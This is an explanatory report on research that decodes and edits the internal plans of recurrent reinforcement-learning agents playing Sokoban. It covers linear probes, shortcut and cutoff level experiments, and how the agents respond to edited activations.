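# Editing the internal plans of recurrent agents that play Sokoban

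## Sokoban, the recurrent agents and their plans

Some neural networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban have activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) that contain a readable record of the moves they are going to make. The networks developed this record while learning the game from reward alone, without built-in rules or instructions to look ahead. Since 2024, researchers have decoded the record and overwritten it mid-game to see what the agent (the network together with the player it steers) did next.

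These experiments allow fairly direct tests of what a plan inside a network does. When someone alters an agent's plan, the agent might follow the altered plan, repair it or ignore it. If it follows the altered plan, the alteration may have changed only its route, or also the outcome it works towards.

### The puzzle

A Sokoban level is a grid of wall and floor squares, with boxes on some floor squares and targets on others. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The level ends when every box is on a target. The version that researchers use has four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8×8 squares, and the game stops after about 120 steps if the player has not finished.

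Sokoban is difficult mostly because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. A box in a corner can never be moved, because walls on two adjoining sides block the squares where the player would need to stand. A box against a long outer wall can slide along it but never come away from it. A position from which the level can no longer be solved is called a deadlock, and the push that causes one can look like progress. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may block a corridor that another box still has to pass through. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that, on boards of unlimited size, it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

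The scoring comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017). The agent loses 0.1 points at every step, gains 1 when it pushes a box onto a target, loses 1 when it pushes one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. Without the point per box, an untrained agent moving at random would have nothing to learn from, because it would almost never solve a whole level. The matching penalty stops the agent from collecting points by repeatedly pushing one box on and off its target. An agent that solves a four-box level in 30 steps without ever taking a box off a target scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. A ten-step detour would lower the score to 10, so training favours the shorter of two routes that both work.

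### A network with no model of the game

Many game-playing programs plan explicitly. MuZero, for example, learns a model that predicts what will follow from each move, then runs a tree search over that model to choose a move. A model-free agent has no such model or search procedure. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether such an agent could still learn to behave like a planner.

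The agents learn by an actor-critic method. At each step the network outputs a probability for every possible move (the policy, or actor) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the value, or critic). Training compares the reward *g* that actually followed with the estimate *v*, and shifts the network's weights in the direction (*g* − *v*)∇log π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the move *a* that it made. This rule, which contains no terms for boxes, routes or looking ahead, makes a move more probable in similar positions if it turned out better than expected, and less probable if it turned out worse.

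The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The most important version for this report is DRC(3,3), which has three layers and does three rounds of computation per move.

An encoder first uses convolution to turn the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square. Convolution computes a square's new numbers from the old ones at that square and around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

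The encoded board then goes to a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent layer, meaning that it carries a memory from one moment to the next. The memory is the cell state *c*, and from it the layer computes an output, the hidden state *h*. At each update

*c*(new) = *f* · *c*(old) + *i* · *u*, and *h* = *o* · tanh(*c*(new)),

where *u* is the new content and the gates *f*, *i* and *o* set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new content to write, and how much to pass on. In a ConvLSTM the gates and the new content all come from 3×3 convolutions. The memory therefore has the shape of the board, with 32 cell-state numbers and 32 hidden-state numbers per square in each layer. Each of the 32 is a channel, which one can picture as a separate sheet laid over the board.

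Before every move, the network runs this stack three times, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a tick. On each tick, every layer receives the encoded board, its own previous hidden state and the output of the layer below, except that the bottom layer receives the top layer's output from the previous tick instead. A 3×3 filter covers only a square and its immediate neighbours, so the filters can spread information at most nine squares between moves. A shortcut called pool-and-inject spreads information faster by taking the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeding a mixture of these back into the layer.

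After the third tick, an output head flattens the top layer's hidden state, passes it through 256 ordinary units and produces the move probabilities and the value. The cell and hidden states carry over to the next step, so the network can, in principle, keep what it has computed about a push forty steps away in memory until the push is due.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for the 2017 imagination-based agent when Guez and colleagues re-ran it in their own framework. They also released their levels as the Boxoban set, which has three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered grade contains 900,000 training levels taken directly from a level generator. The medium grade contains only levels that a weaker trained network failed ten times in a row. The hard grade contains 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) trained on the two easier grades failed ten times.

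### Thinking steps

The earliest sign of planning came from the agents' behaviour. Guez and colleagues held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while their networks kept running. The agents solved about 5% more medium levels with these "thinking steps" than without them. A comparison network whose memory was a flat list of numbers, not arranged like the board, did not improve.

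Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and found much the same. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight decline beyond sixteen. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, the agent with no time to think put the first box on a target about four steps too early, the sort of greedy push that ends in deadlock. The agent also seems to make thinking time for itself by sometimes walking in a circle before touching any box. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that would otherwise have come in the first five steps.

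This suggests planning, but extra computation could also help the network represent the current position more accurately or apply a complicated rule of thumb more reliably. To tell these explanations apart, one has to examine the network's internal computation.

### Two trained networks

Two groups did so at about the same time, Taufeeque's and that of Bush, Chung and colleagues, most of whom were at the University of Cambridge. The second group's paper is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both groups studied a DRC(3,3) trained on the unfiltered Boxoban levels, but they trained separate networks, and their training conditions differed more than the shared name suggests.

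| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 board, each square coded as one of seven symbols | 10×10 colour image, including the outer wall |
| Actions | four directions, or standing still | four directions |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Step penalty as printed | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Numbers a probe reads per square | 32, from the cell state of one layer | 192, from both states of all three layers |
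| Levels used to test the probes | unfiltered | hard |

The second network has 1.29 million parameters and solves 76.6% of medium levels. The discrepancy in the step penalty may just be a misprint. Guez and colleagues also printed −0.01, though they said they followed the 2017 scheme, which uses −0.1. If the Cambridge agent was trained with the smaller penalty, a ten-step detour reduced its reward by only 0.1, so it had less incentive to learn short routes.

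Percentages from the two groups are not directly comparable because the network, the levels and the method of measurement all differ.

### Reading the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Bush and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as a sequence of potential future actions, but they say an agent *is planning* only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. The groups differ on whether the DRC searches, in the sense of generating rival plans and selecting the best. For the editing experiments, the plan is just the set of future moves and pushes that one can read from the activations at a given moment.

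The reading tool is a linear probe. Its input is the 32 cell-state numbers at one square, written *g*. For each possible answer *k*, the probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*ₖ, and computes the score *w*ₖ · *g* by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. It picks the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, which it learns from recorded games in which the later moves are known. The probe is deliberately too small to work out a Sokoban solution by itself, so if it predicts well, the network must already have done most of the computation.

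The probes look for two direction concepts, one for the agent and one for the boxes. Each assigns every square of the board either a direction or NEVER. The box concept gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. For the agent concept, Bush and colleagues use the side from which the agent will next enter the square, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction in which it will next leave.

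A small board shows the difference. Suppose the top row consists of four floor squares, A to D, with a box on B and a target on D. The agent stands on a fifth square, E, directly below A, and everything else is wall. The solution takes three moves. The agent goes up to A, then right onto B, which pushes the box to C, then right onto C, which pushes the box to D. Before the first move the correct labels are these:

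| Square | Agent next enters | Agent next leaves | Box next pushed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from below | to the right | NEVER |
| B (box) | from the left | to the right | to the right |
| C | from the left | NEVER | to the right |
| D (target) | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| E (agent) | NEVER | upwards | NEVER |

The labels concern the future, so they change as the game goes on. Once the agent has stepped onto A, the entry label for A becomes NEVER, because the agent will not come back. The labels also depend on what this agent will do, even if that is a mistake a good player would avoid.

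On real boards most squares get NEVER, so a probe that always gave this answer would be right nearly all the time but useless. Both groups therefore report F1 scores. For a given answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of the true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Bush and colleagues got F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four box directions from the second layer, and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the agent directions from the third. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the activations. For box pushes it scored 0.96 on NEVER, zero on three of the four directions and 0.31 on the fourth. So the information comes from the network's computation, and a simple classifier can't read it directly from the board.

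Letting the probe read a 3×3 patch of activations added little. The network stores most of its information about a square at that square's own position in the grid, so an experimenter who wants to change the plan for one square knows where to edit. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found single channels that hold planned moves in one direction and can be read without a probe. They named these path channels.

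Taufeeque and colleagues report F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions on their hard levels. Their box probe predicts at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance. For scale, the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long.

In both networks, planned pushes are easier to decode than planned walking. Bush and colleagues inspected decoded plans by eye and found that most errors were in how the agent would walk between pushes. They think the network plans the box routes first and then fits the walking around them, which would make sense because the boxes are the hard part of the puzzle.

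The plan is laid out in space, like arrows drawn on a map. Bush and colleagues tested the alternative that the network stores an ordered list of actions. They trained probes on the whole board's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights and did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. An arrow map does not specify some things, such as which of two boxes the agent will push first.

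Bush and colleagues also used probes to study how the plan changes during thinking steps. They gave their agent five thinking steps (fifteen ticks) and decoded its plan after each tick. The decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely as the ticks went by. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly saw the decoded plan grow longer and more accurate.

### From a readable plan to a used one

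None of this establishes that the agent uses the plan. A network can carry information that no later computation uses, so the arrows might predict the moves without helping to select them. Bush and colleagues did find that, during training, the agent began to benefit from thinking steps at about the time its plan became readable. That is also a correlation, and two abilities that both improve with training could easily rise together.

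Testing whether a network uses a plan requires changing its activations, and Taufeeque and colleagues include this requirement in their definition. Let *z*ₜ be the network's activations at the present time *t*, *s*ₖ a possible board at some later time *k*, and *m* a simple model such as a linear probe. The network causally represents a plan if two conditions hold. First, *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) matches, on average and with sufficient accuracy, the action *a*ₖ that the agent takes at time *k*. Second, if someone modifies *z*ₜ so that *m* yields a different plan, the agent's later actions match the new plan. A car's speedometer meets only the first condition, since turning the needle by hand does not make the car go faster.

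The probe's weights can also be used to edit the activations. Adding *w*ₖ to the activations at a square writes in answer *k*, because *w*ₖ points in the direction that raises the probe's score for that answer.

The second condition can count against an agent that corrects a bad plan. Suppose an experimenter writes in a push that leads straight to deadlock, and the network replaces it with a better one within a tick or two. Strictly, this counts against a causally represented plan under the definition, because the agent did not do what the edited activations predicted. Yet an agent that repairs a bad plan is surely a better planner than one that carries it out. A low success rate for an edit can therefore mean either that the plan has no influence or that the agent corrected it, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

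### Steps, routes, assignments and ends

Even when an edit succeeds, it is still unclear how much it changed. For example, a level might have two boxes and two targets, one in the north and one in the south. The boxes look the same to the agent, but we can call them red and blue. The agent plans to push the red box up the left-hand corridor to the north target, then push the blue box to the south target.

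An edit might change a single step, so that red goes one square to the right before the agent brings it back to the left-hand corridor and carries on as before. It might change the route, the sequence of squares along which the box travels, so that red goes up the right-hand corridor but still arrives at the north target. Or it might change the assignment of boxes to targets, so that red ends up in the south and blue in the north. In all of these cases the agent is still working to get every box onto a target. If an edit changed that goal, the agent might instead work to get red against the east wall, where there is no target, and leave it there.

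These changes are easy to confuse from the agent's behaviour alone. If red starts moving towards the right-hand corridor, the agent could be following a new route or a new assignment. If red finishes against the east wall, the agent may have acquired a new goal, but it's at least as likely that the edit caused a mistake or disrupted the agent's computation. Telling these apart requires an obstacle test, in which the experimenter blocks the expected route after the edit and watches what the agent does. An agent with the goal of getting red to the east wall should find another way there, whereas one that only had a few arrows changed should get stuck or go back to filling targets.

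So it matters which activations the researchers changed, whether they made the edit once or renewed it at every step, and what they counted as success. Does the agent carry out an altered plan to the end of the level, or only while the edit is maintained? Does it revise a plan that cannot work, and can it find a way around walls and boxes that appeared after the plan formed? Has any edit so far changed the agent's goal rather than just its route?

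## Steering the agent onto a longer route

A direct way to test whether an agent uses its plan is to write a worse plan into its activations and see whether the agent carries it out. The new plan should be worse because an agent that switches to a better one might have found it anyway. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, their agent takes the short one. They used the weights of their probes to edit the agent's cell state, then counted how often it solved the level with the long solution.

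### Levels with two solutions

In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent starts in one part of the board, and all the boxes and targets are in another. A short path and a long path connect the two parts. In a Box-Shortcut level, three of the four boxes start next to targets, so placing them takes almost no planning. The fourth starts further away, and the agent can push it to a target by a short route or a long one.

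Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each kind by hand, then rotated and reflected each design to get eight versions, making 200 levels of each kind. The probe has a separate vector for each direction, and the long route starts in all four directions across the versions of a design, so no single vector can account for a high score. A rotated or reflected level is still the same puzzle, so each set of 200 levels contains only 25 independent designs.

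An edit that sends the agent on a longer route has to overcome a preference for short routes that it acquired in training. The penalty per step was only 0.01, but training also used a discount rate of 0.97, so a reward counts for 3% less with every step the agent takes before receiving it. The 10 points for finishing a level are worth 10 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 5.4 when 20 steps away and about 4.8 when 24 steps away. A four-step detour therefore reduces the value of the finishing bonus by about 0.6 points, while adding only 0.04 in step penalties.

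### Adding the probe's vectors

To write answer *k* into the square at position (*x*, *y*), Bush and colleagues add the probe's weight vector for that answer to the 32 cell-state numbers there:

*g*′(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) + *w*ₖ.

The edit adds *w*ₖ to *g*, which changes the probe's score for *k* from *w*ₖ · *g* to *w*ₖ · (*g* + *w*ₖ) = *w*ₖ · *g* + |*w*ₖ|². The score therefore always rises, by the squared length of *w*ₖ. The score for another answer *j* changes by *w*ⱼ · *w*ₖ, which can be positive or negative. The probe switches from *j* to *k* only if |*w*ₖ|² − *w*ⱼ · *w*ₖ is larger than *j*'s original lead over *k*, so the edit makes *k* more likely but doesn't guarantee that the probe will choose it. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more exact edit that raises the score to a chosen value.

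The edit has two parts. In the short-route part, the researchers add the vector for NEVER to the squares along the short route at every step until the level ends. In the directional part, they add the vector for a direction at the start of the long route, but only until the agent has taken that first step or push. They take the vectors from the agent probe in Agent-Shortcut levels and from the box probe in Box-Shortcut levels.

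Repeating an edit can make it stronger than the formula suggests. Each of the three ticks in a step multiplies the old contents of the cell state by the gate *f*. If *f* stayed at 0.9, about 73% of an added vector would remain one step later, and repeated additions would build up to about 3.7 times the original vector. If *f* stayed at 0.5, only an eighth would remain and there would be little build-up. The size of a repeated edit is hard to predict because the gates vary between channels and over time.

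### An agent level, step by step

The small made-up level below follows the Agent-Shortcut pattern. The agent starts at S, # is a wall, lowercase letters are floor, and D is the door to a room with all the boxes and targets.

```
f  g  h  i  j
e  #  #  #  k
S  a  b  c  D
```

The short route to the door goes through a, b and c and takes four moves. The long route goes up the left side, along the top and down the right side, and takes eight.

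The algorithm first lists the squares of the short route (a, b and c) and records the first square of the long route, e, which the agent would enter from below. At every step, it then adds the NEVER vector to the cell state at a, b and c. Until the agent has stood on e, it also adds the vector for "entered from below" at e.

If the edit works, the agent first moves up to e. From then on, only a, b and c receive vectors. Squares f, g, h, i, j, k and D never receive any, so the network has to compute the last seven moves to the door itself.

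Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan after four steps in several of their levels, with and without the edit. In these examples, the edited agent's plan follows the long route. The arrows on the short route disappear, as expected, since the edit puts NEVER there directly. The arrows on the rest of the long route are more informative, because the agent must have extended the route itself.

But the agent doesn't need much persistence to finish the long way once it has started. If the short way takes *S* moves and the long way *L*, then after *x* moves along the long way, turning back takes *x* + *S* moves and going on takes *L* − *x*. Turning back is therefore quicker only while *x* < (*L* − *S*)/2. In the example, this is true only at the first two positions, S and e. The two options are equal at f, and from g onwards even an unedited agent would do best to continue. So a plan decoded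 after four steps may be one the agent would have formed from that position without the edit.

### A box level, step by step

Pushing a box the long way is harder because the agent has to keep moving to the correct side of it. In this second made-up level, B is the fourth box, T is its target, and the dots and lowercase letters are floor. The diagram leaves out the rest of the board.

```
#  T  x  y  .
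#  n  #  p  .
#  m  #  q  #
.  B  r  s  #
.  .  .  .  #
```

The agent starts directly below the box. It can solve this part of the level in three moves by pushing the box up through m and n to T. The longer route is to push the box right to s, up to y and left to T, which takes thirteen moves, of which seven are pushes and six are walking.

At every step, the algorithm adds the box probe's NEVER vector at m and n. It also adds the vector for "pushed to the right" at B until the box leaves its starting square. After that first push, the algorithm adds no more direction vectors, so the agent has to produce the remaining six pushes by itself.

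The edit also doesn't specify how the agent should walk. The agent has to go round to the left of the box before the first push, get underneath it when it reaches s, and get to its right when it reaches y. An agent that completes the longer route has worked out these steps to suit a box route that the edit started. This fits the idea that the network plans the box routes first. It is also hard to explain if the edit only triggers a single move, as it might when the edited square is next to the agent.

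A box can be even harder to turn back than an agent. In this level, after one push to the right, returning the box to the short route takes ten moves, the same as continuing along the long one. After the second push, the agent can't push the box back, because the agent would need to stand on the square to the right of s, which is a wall.

### Success rates

Bush and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. They edited one layer at a time and repeated the test with five separately trained probes. For comparison, they ran the same test with vectors from five probes with random weights, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the average percentage of successes and the standard deviation over the five repetitions.

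| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

When the researchers edited only the third layer, the agent took the longer route in about 198 of 200 Agent-Shortcut levels and pushed the box along the longer route in about 161 of 200 Box-Shortcut levels. These rates are high given that all three layers hold a version of the plan, so the two unedited layers could still have contained the short route, at least at first.

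Box edits worked better in the third layer, even though box directions are easiest to decode from the second and the third layer's F1 scores are only 0.81 to 0.88. The third layer may have an advantage because the output head receives its hidden state directly, as does the bottom layer on the next tick. An edit there can influence both the next move and the next round of planning without passing through another layer first.

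### Why random vectors sometimes work

In five of the six conditions, random vectors made the agent take the longer route about 30% of the time. This rate is surprisingly high, since the vectors are not supposed to represent anything and the unedited agent takes the short route.

Success rates varied widely between random vectors. The mean was near 30% and the standard deviation was above 30 percentage points, which implies that some vectors did almost nothing while others worked in a large share of the levels. For example, success rates of 0, 0, 10, 50 and 90% have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of about 35 points.

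Random vectors may work partly because they overlap by chance with the real ones. In a space of 32 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√32 ≈ 0.18 in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A random vector of the same length as the NEVER vector would therefore typically raise or lower the NEVER score by about 18% as much as the real vector would. When the edit is repeated at every step, that may be enough to steer the agent away from the short route. Random vectors could also work without resembling NEVER. If they disrupt the activations along the short route enough, the network may no longer be able to form a plan there, leaving only the long route.

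Disruption might also account for some of the trained vectors' successes. This concern is greatest for box edits in the first layer, where trained vectors succeeded in 56.2% of levels and random ones in 31.5%. It is smallest for box edits in the third layer, where random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of levels. The trained vectors' 80.6% success rate there must therefore depend heavily on what they encode. This is probably the experiment's best result, even though the agent-route figures are higher.

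A linear probe of this type has essentially one best set of weights for a given set of data, so five training runs should produce nearly identical vectors. The small standard deviations therefore show only that the trained probes differed little, and can't be used to estimate how much success would vary over a new set of level designs.

### Strength, number of squares and the missing barrier

Bush and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by a strength α, making the edit *g*′ = *g* + α*w*ₖ. The main experiment used α = 1. The edit succeeded less often when α was too low or too high. A weak edit hardly changes what the network represents, and a very strong one pushes the activations to values that never occur in normal play.

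They also varied the number of squares in the directional part from none to three. With two squares in the agent level above, the algorithm would write in the moves onto e and f, and with three it would add the move onto g. Extra squares helped when α was low and hurt when it was high. This makes sense if the agent needs a certain amount of prompting, from either one strong arrow or several weak ones, and if too much disrupts the computation.

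When Bush and colleagues used only the direction vectors, without the NEVER vectors, success fell in both kinds of level, but far more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the agent plans its own walking and its box routes by different mechanisms, and that its walking depends more on which squares to avoid.

The rules of the game could also produce much of this difference. In the agent level above, the direction vector stops permanently once the agent reaches e, because the algorithm checks only whether the agent has ever stood there. Without NEVER marks on the short route, the agent is then free to turn round, and it should, because the door is five moves away by the short route and seven by the long one. In the box level, one push makes the two routes equally long, and a second makes the choice permanent. So one arrow might be enough to commit a box but not an agent, even if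 the network planned both in the same way. Comparing levels in which turning back takes the same number of moves could separate the two explanations.

### What a NEVER vector writes into the network

The probe uses NEVER only as a prediction, but adding the NEVER vector to the agent's cell state works more like putting up a barrier. Bush and colleagues (ICLR 2025) described the direction vectors as encouraging the agent to step onto certain squares and the NEVER vectors as encouraging it to avoid others.

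The NEVER vector may contain some of the network's representation of walls, because the probe learned from every square on the board, and wall squares are always labelled NEVER. In that case, the edit would change the agent's information about the board, and the agent would take the longer route just as it would to get around any wall. This would still show that the agent can replan, but not that the edit changed its plan directly.

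The agent is less likely to mistake a NEVER vector for a wall because the encoder feeds the real board, with open floor on the short route, into every layer on every tick. The trials without NEVER vectors are better evidence, because a direction vector can't be mistaken for a wall. When one alone sends a box the long way, the edit has most likely changed the plan itself. Leaving out the NEVER vectors reduced success less in Box-Shortcut levels than in Agent-Shortcut levels, so the box results are also more convincing on this point.

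A wall and a NEVER mark may also differ less inside the network than on the board. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that obstacles lead to negative values in the channels that hold the plan. The network's filters carry these values backwards along the route, which removes its last few steps and lets another route emerge. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the path-channel paper, that both groups' probes combined information from channels of this type, and that subtracting activation from such a channel inhibits a path. If the Cambridge network works the same way, a NEVER vector would suppress the planned moves on a square much as a real obstacle does.

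### The same edits in other networks

Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment on two DRC agents of other shapes, each trained for 100 million steps. DRC(1,9) has one layer that it runs nine times per move, while DRC(9,1) has nine layers that it runs once per move. Both do nine layer computations in sequence per move, but DRC(9,1) has no extra ticks. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

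Edits to the one-layer agent were very successful in Agent-Shortcut levels and somewhat less so in Box-Shortcut levels, where they still clearly beat random vectors. The nine-layer agent needed vectors four times as strong. Its box directions can be read from layers 6, 7 and 8, but box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe is slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues think the later layers may hold a copy of the box plan that only layer 6 can change. Agent-route edits worked better in the later layers, perhaps because those layers work out how the agent must walk to carry out the box plan.

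They also tried a ResNet, a feed-forward network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between steps. It too needed vectors four times as strong. Edits after its first block were very successful in both kinds of level, although the probes read the plan more accurately from later blocks. The agent probably forms a rough plan early and refines it later, so an early edit can still affect the later plan.

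The ResNet result also limits what we can conclude about the DRC. A network without memory can't keep an edited plan, because it computes everything afresh from the board at each step. If such a network can still complete the longer route, then an agent doesn't need to keep the new plan in memory to do so. Renewed NEVER marks and the agent's changing position on the board can be enough.

### Following an edited plan and adopting it

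The experiment gives good evidence that the decoded plan influences what the agent does. Changing a few squares altered the agent's behaviour over many later moves, in the direction the probe's labels predicted, and left the rest of its play intact. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still put all four boxes on targets. Bush and colleagues also used the same vectors in what they call Cutoff levels, where the edit helps the agent solve some it would otherwise fail.

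The edits changed the route. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent walks further to reach the same boxes. In a Box-Shortcut level, the fourth box travels further to reach its target. The agent works towards the same end in both cases, but the scoring could not have revealed anything else, because an unsolved level counts as a failure. The success rate also doesn't show why edits to the third layer failed in 19% of Box-Shortcut levels. The agent may have kept to the short route, or the edit may have disrupted its play so much that it didn't finish.

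The edits begin at the first step of the level, when the network has had only a few ticks to plan and its decoded routes are often still incomplete, so the agent did not have to give up a settled plan. Steering a plan while it forms may be much easier than replacing a finished one. Giving the agent a few thinking steps before adding the vectors would test this.

It is also unclear whether the agent ever adopted the long route as its own plan. The NEVER vectors stayed on the short route until the end of the level, so the agent never chose between the two routes without interference. Once it had started along the long route, its position or the box's had often made that route the better option. A stronger test would remove all the added vectors early, while the short route was still quicker, and see which way the agent went. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped writing a suboptimal plan into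 their own network, the agent in most cases formed a better one and followed it. However, they had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the activations may still have contained the original plan.

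## Adding a missing step to a failing plan

In the shortcut levels, the edits made a good plan worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve a bad plan, using levels where the agent's own plan leads to deadlock within a few moves. They wrote one or two arrows from a working solution into the cell state and counted how many levels the agent then solved. The unedited agent solves none of these levels, so any success must come from the edit, though not necessarily from what the arrows represent.

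### A push that seals a corridor

In this made-up level, the agent starts at S. B and C are boxes, T and U are targets, and the dots and lowercase letters are floor. The diagram shows only part of the board.

```
#  #  U  #  #
#  #  C  #  #
#  #  b  #  #
#  #  a  #  #
#  #  T  #  #
.  p  B  s  .
.  .  g  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

In the tempting two-move plan, the agent steps up to g, then up again, which pushes B onto T and earns a point. But B now blocks the corridor. The agent can't get above B to push it back out, and pushing it further up only jams it against C. C never reaches U, so the agent fails the level.

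The solution takes twenty moves. The agent walks round to p and pushes B right to s. It then goes up the corridor, pushes C onto U and comes back down. Finally, it pushes B left to its original square, moves to the square below B and pushes it up onto T.

The 200 Cutoff levels follow this pattern. Bush and colleagues designed 25 of them, with corridors of varying length, and made the rest by rotating and reflecting these as before. When they held the agent still for a few thinking steps at the start, it solved the vast majority of the levels.

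FAR.AI's network makes similar greedy pushes on ordinary levels. According to *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about that network, when a level can't be solved without thinking steps, those steps make the network place the first three boxes much later but hardly change when it places the fourth. In the level above, the working solution likewise puts its first box on a target at move 8 instead of move 2.

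### Why longer corridors need more time

A related set of levels shows what the agent does with the time. These have the same layout, except that the agent starts right next to the box, so its first move can already lose the level. Bush and colleagues made versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, with 80 levels at each length, and looked for the number of thinking steps at which the agent solved at least half of them. (Their text gives the second length as 4 in one place, but the levels have 6.)

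| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The agent needs about one more thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor. This estimate comes from only four corridor lengths, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 2.7 and 6 squares per step.

This is slower than the network can move information. Its filters can carry information nine squares in one step, and the board is only eight squares across, so information about the far box can reach the corridor's entrance before the first move, however long the corridor is. If the agent only had to detect a second box, a long corridor shouldn't take much more time than a short one. A corridor of 14 squares has to bend to fit on the board, so its far end may be close to its entrance in a straight line. So the agent probably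 spends the extra time on some computation that follows the corridor.

The decoded plans fit this explanation. In levels with 14-square corridors, after three ticks the agent plans to step straight into the box. During the thinking steps, its planned walking path grows backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reaches the target there, the plan for the near box also changes, and the agent pushes that box aside. Bush and colleagues show five such levels, all of which the agent fails with no thinking steps and solves with five.

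In the made-up level, the arrows would appear at b, then a, then T. An arrow at T means the agent is going to walk through that square, so it can't leave a box there first. If this arrow is what the hurried agent lacks, adding it should have the same effect as giving the agent time to think.

The Cutoff levels seem harder than the corridor levels. An empty square separates the agent from the box, so the network gets six ticks before the fatal push. That is enough to solve at least half of the six-square corridors, but the network solves no Cutoff levels. Most of the Cutoff corridors may be long, or the designs may be difficult in some other way.

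### Telling the agent where it will walk, or where to push

Bush and colleagues tried three edits, all of which add probe vectors to the cell state of one layer:

- The agent edit adds an agent-direction vector at the target in the entrance. In the made-up level, this is the vector for "entered from below" at T.
- The box edit adds a box-direction vector at the box in front of the entrance, which here means "pushed to the right" at B.
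- The combined edit adds both.

None of them uses a NEVER vector, so the network can't be treating the edit as a wall. The edit also stops as soon as the agent moves the box at the entrance. In the made-up level, that happens at move 4, so the agent has to find the remaining sixteen moves without help.

While it lasts, though, this edit is stronger than the one in the shortcut levels, because the researchers added the vectors at every tick instead of once per step. If the gate *f* stayed at 0.9, six additions in the six ticks before the fatal push would build up to about 4.7 times the original vector, compared with about 1.7 times for two additions, one per step. The same nominal strength α therefore gives different effective strengths in the two experiments.

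The edits led the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed, an effect Bush and colleagues describe as comparable to that of thinking steps. They tested each layer at several strengths, with five trained probes and five random ones. They plotted the success rates but did not tabulate them, and they describe the graphs only qualitatively. They report that the agent edit was highly successful in layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random vectors, but that the box edit was much more successful than the agent edit in layer 3.

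The agent edit sometimes beats the box edit, which is odd because only the box edit adds the push that the agent needs to make. The agent edit just marks a square that the agent will walk onto later.

### Does the network check its plan for conflicts?

Bush and colleagues explain this by what they call plan conflict detection. After the agent edit, the plan has the box ending up on T but the agent walking through T. They infer that the network detects such conflicts either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, an agent arrow in layer 2 would be early enough for the network to compare it with the box's route and change the push. An agent arrow in layer 3 would come too late, but the network would still be updating box routes there, so the box edit could work.

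The pattern rules out some simpler explanations. If agent vectors were just more powerful than box vectors, the agent edit should have worked better than the box edit in both layers. If one layer were just easier to edit, both edits should have worked better there. But parts of the pattern have explanations that don't involve checking.

Layer 3's direct link to the output head may explain the result there. An arrow on the box can immediately influence the next few moves, whereas an arrow at T concerns a square that the agent won't reach for some time. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that, in their network, the channels for the agent's own movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. If the Cambridge network is similar, the box arrows would determine the agent's action at the moment of the fatal push, and an agent arrow in layer 3 would have little effect.

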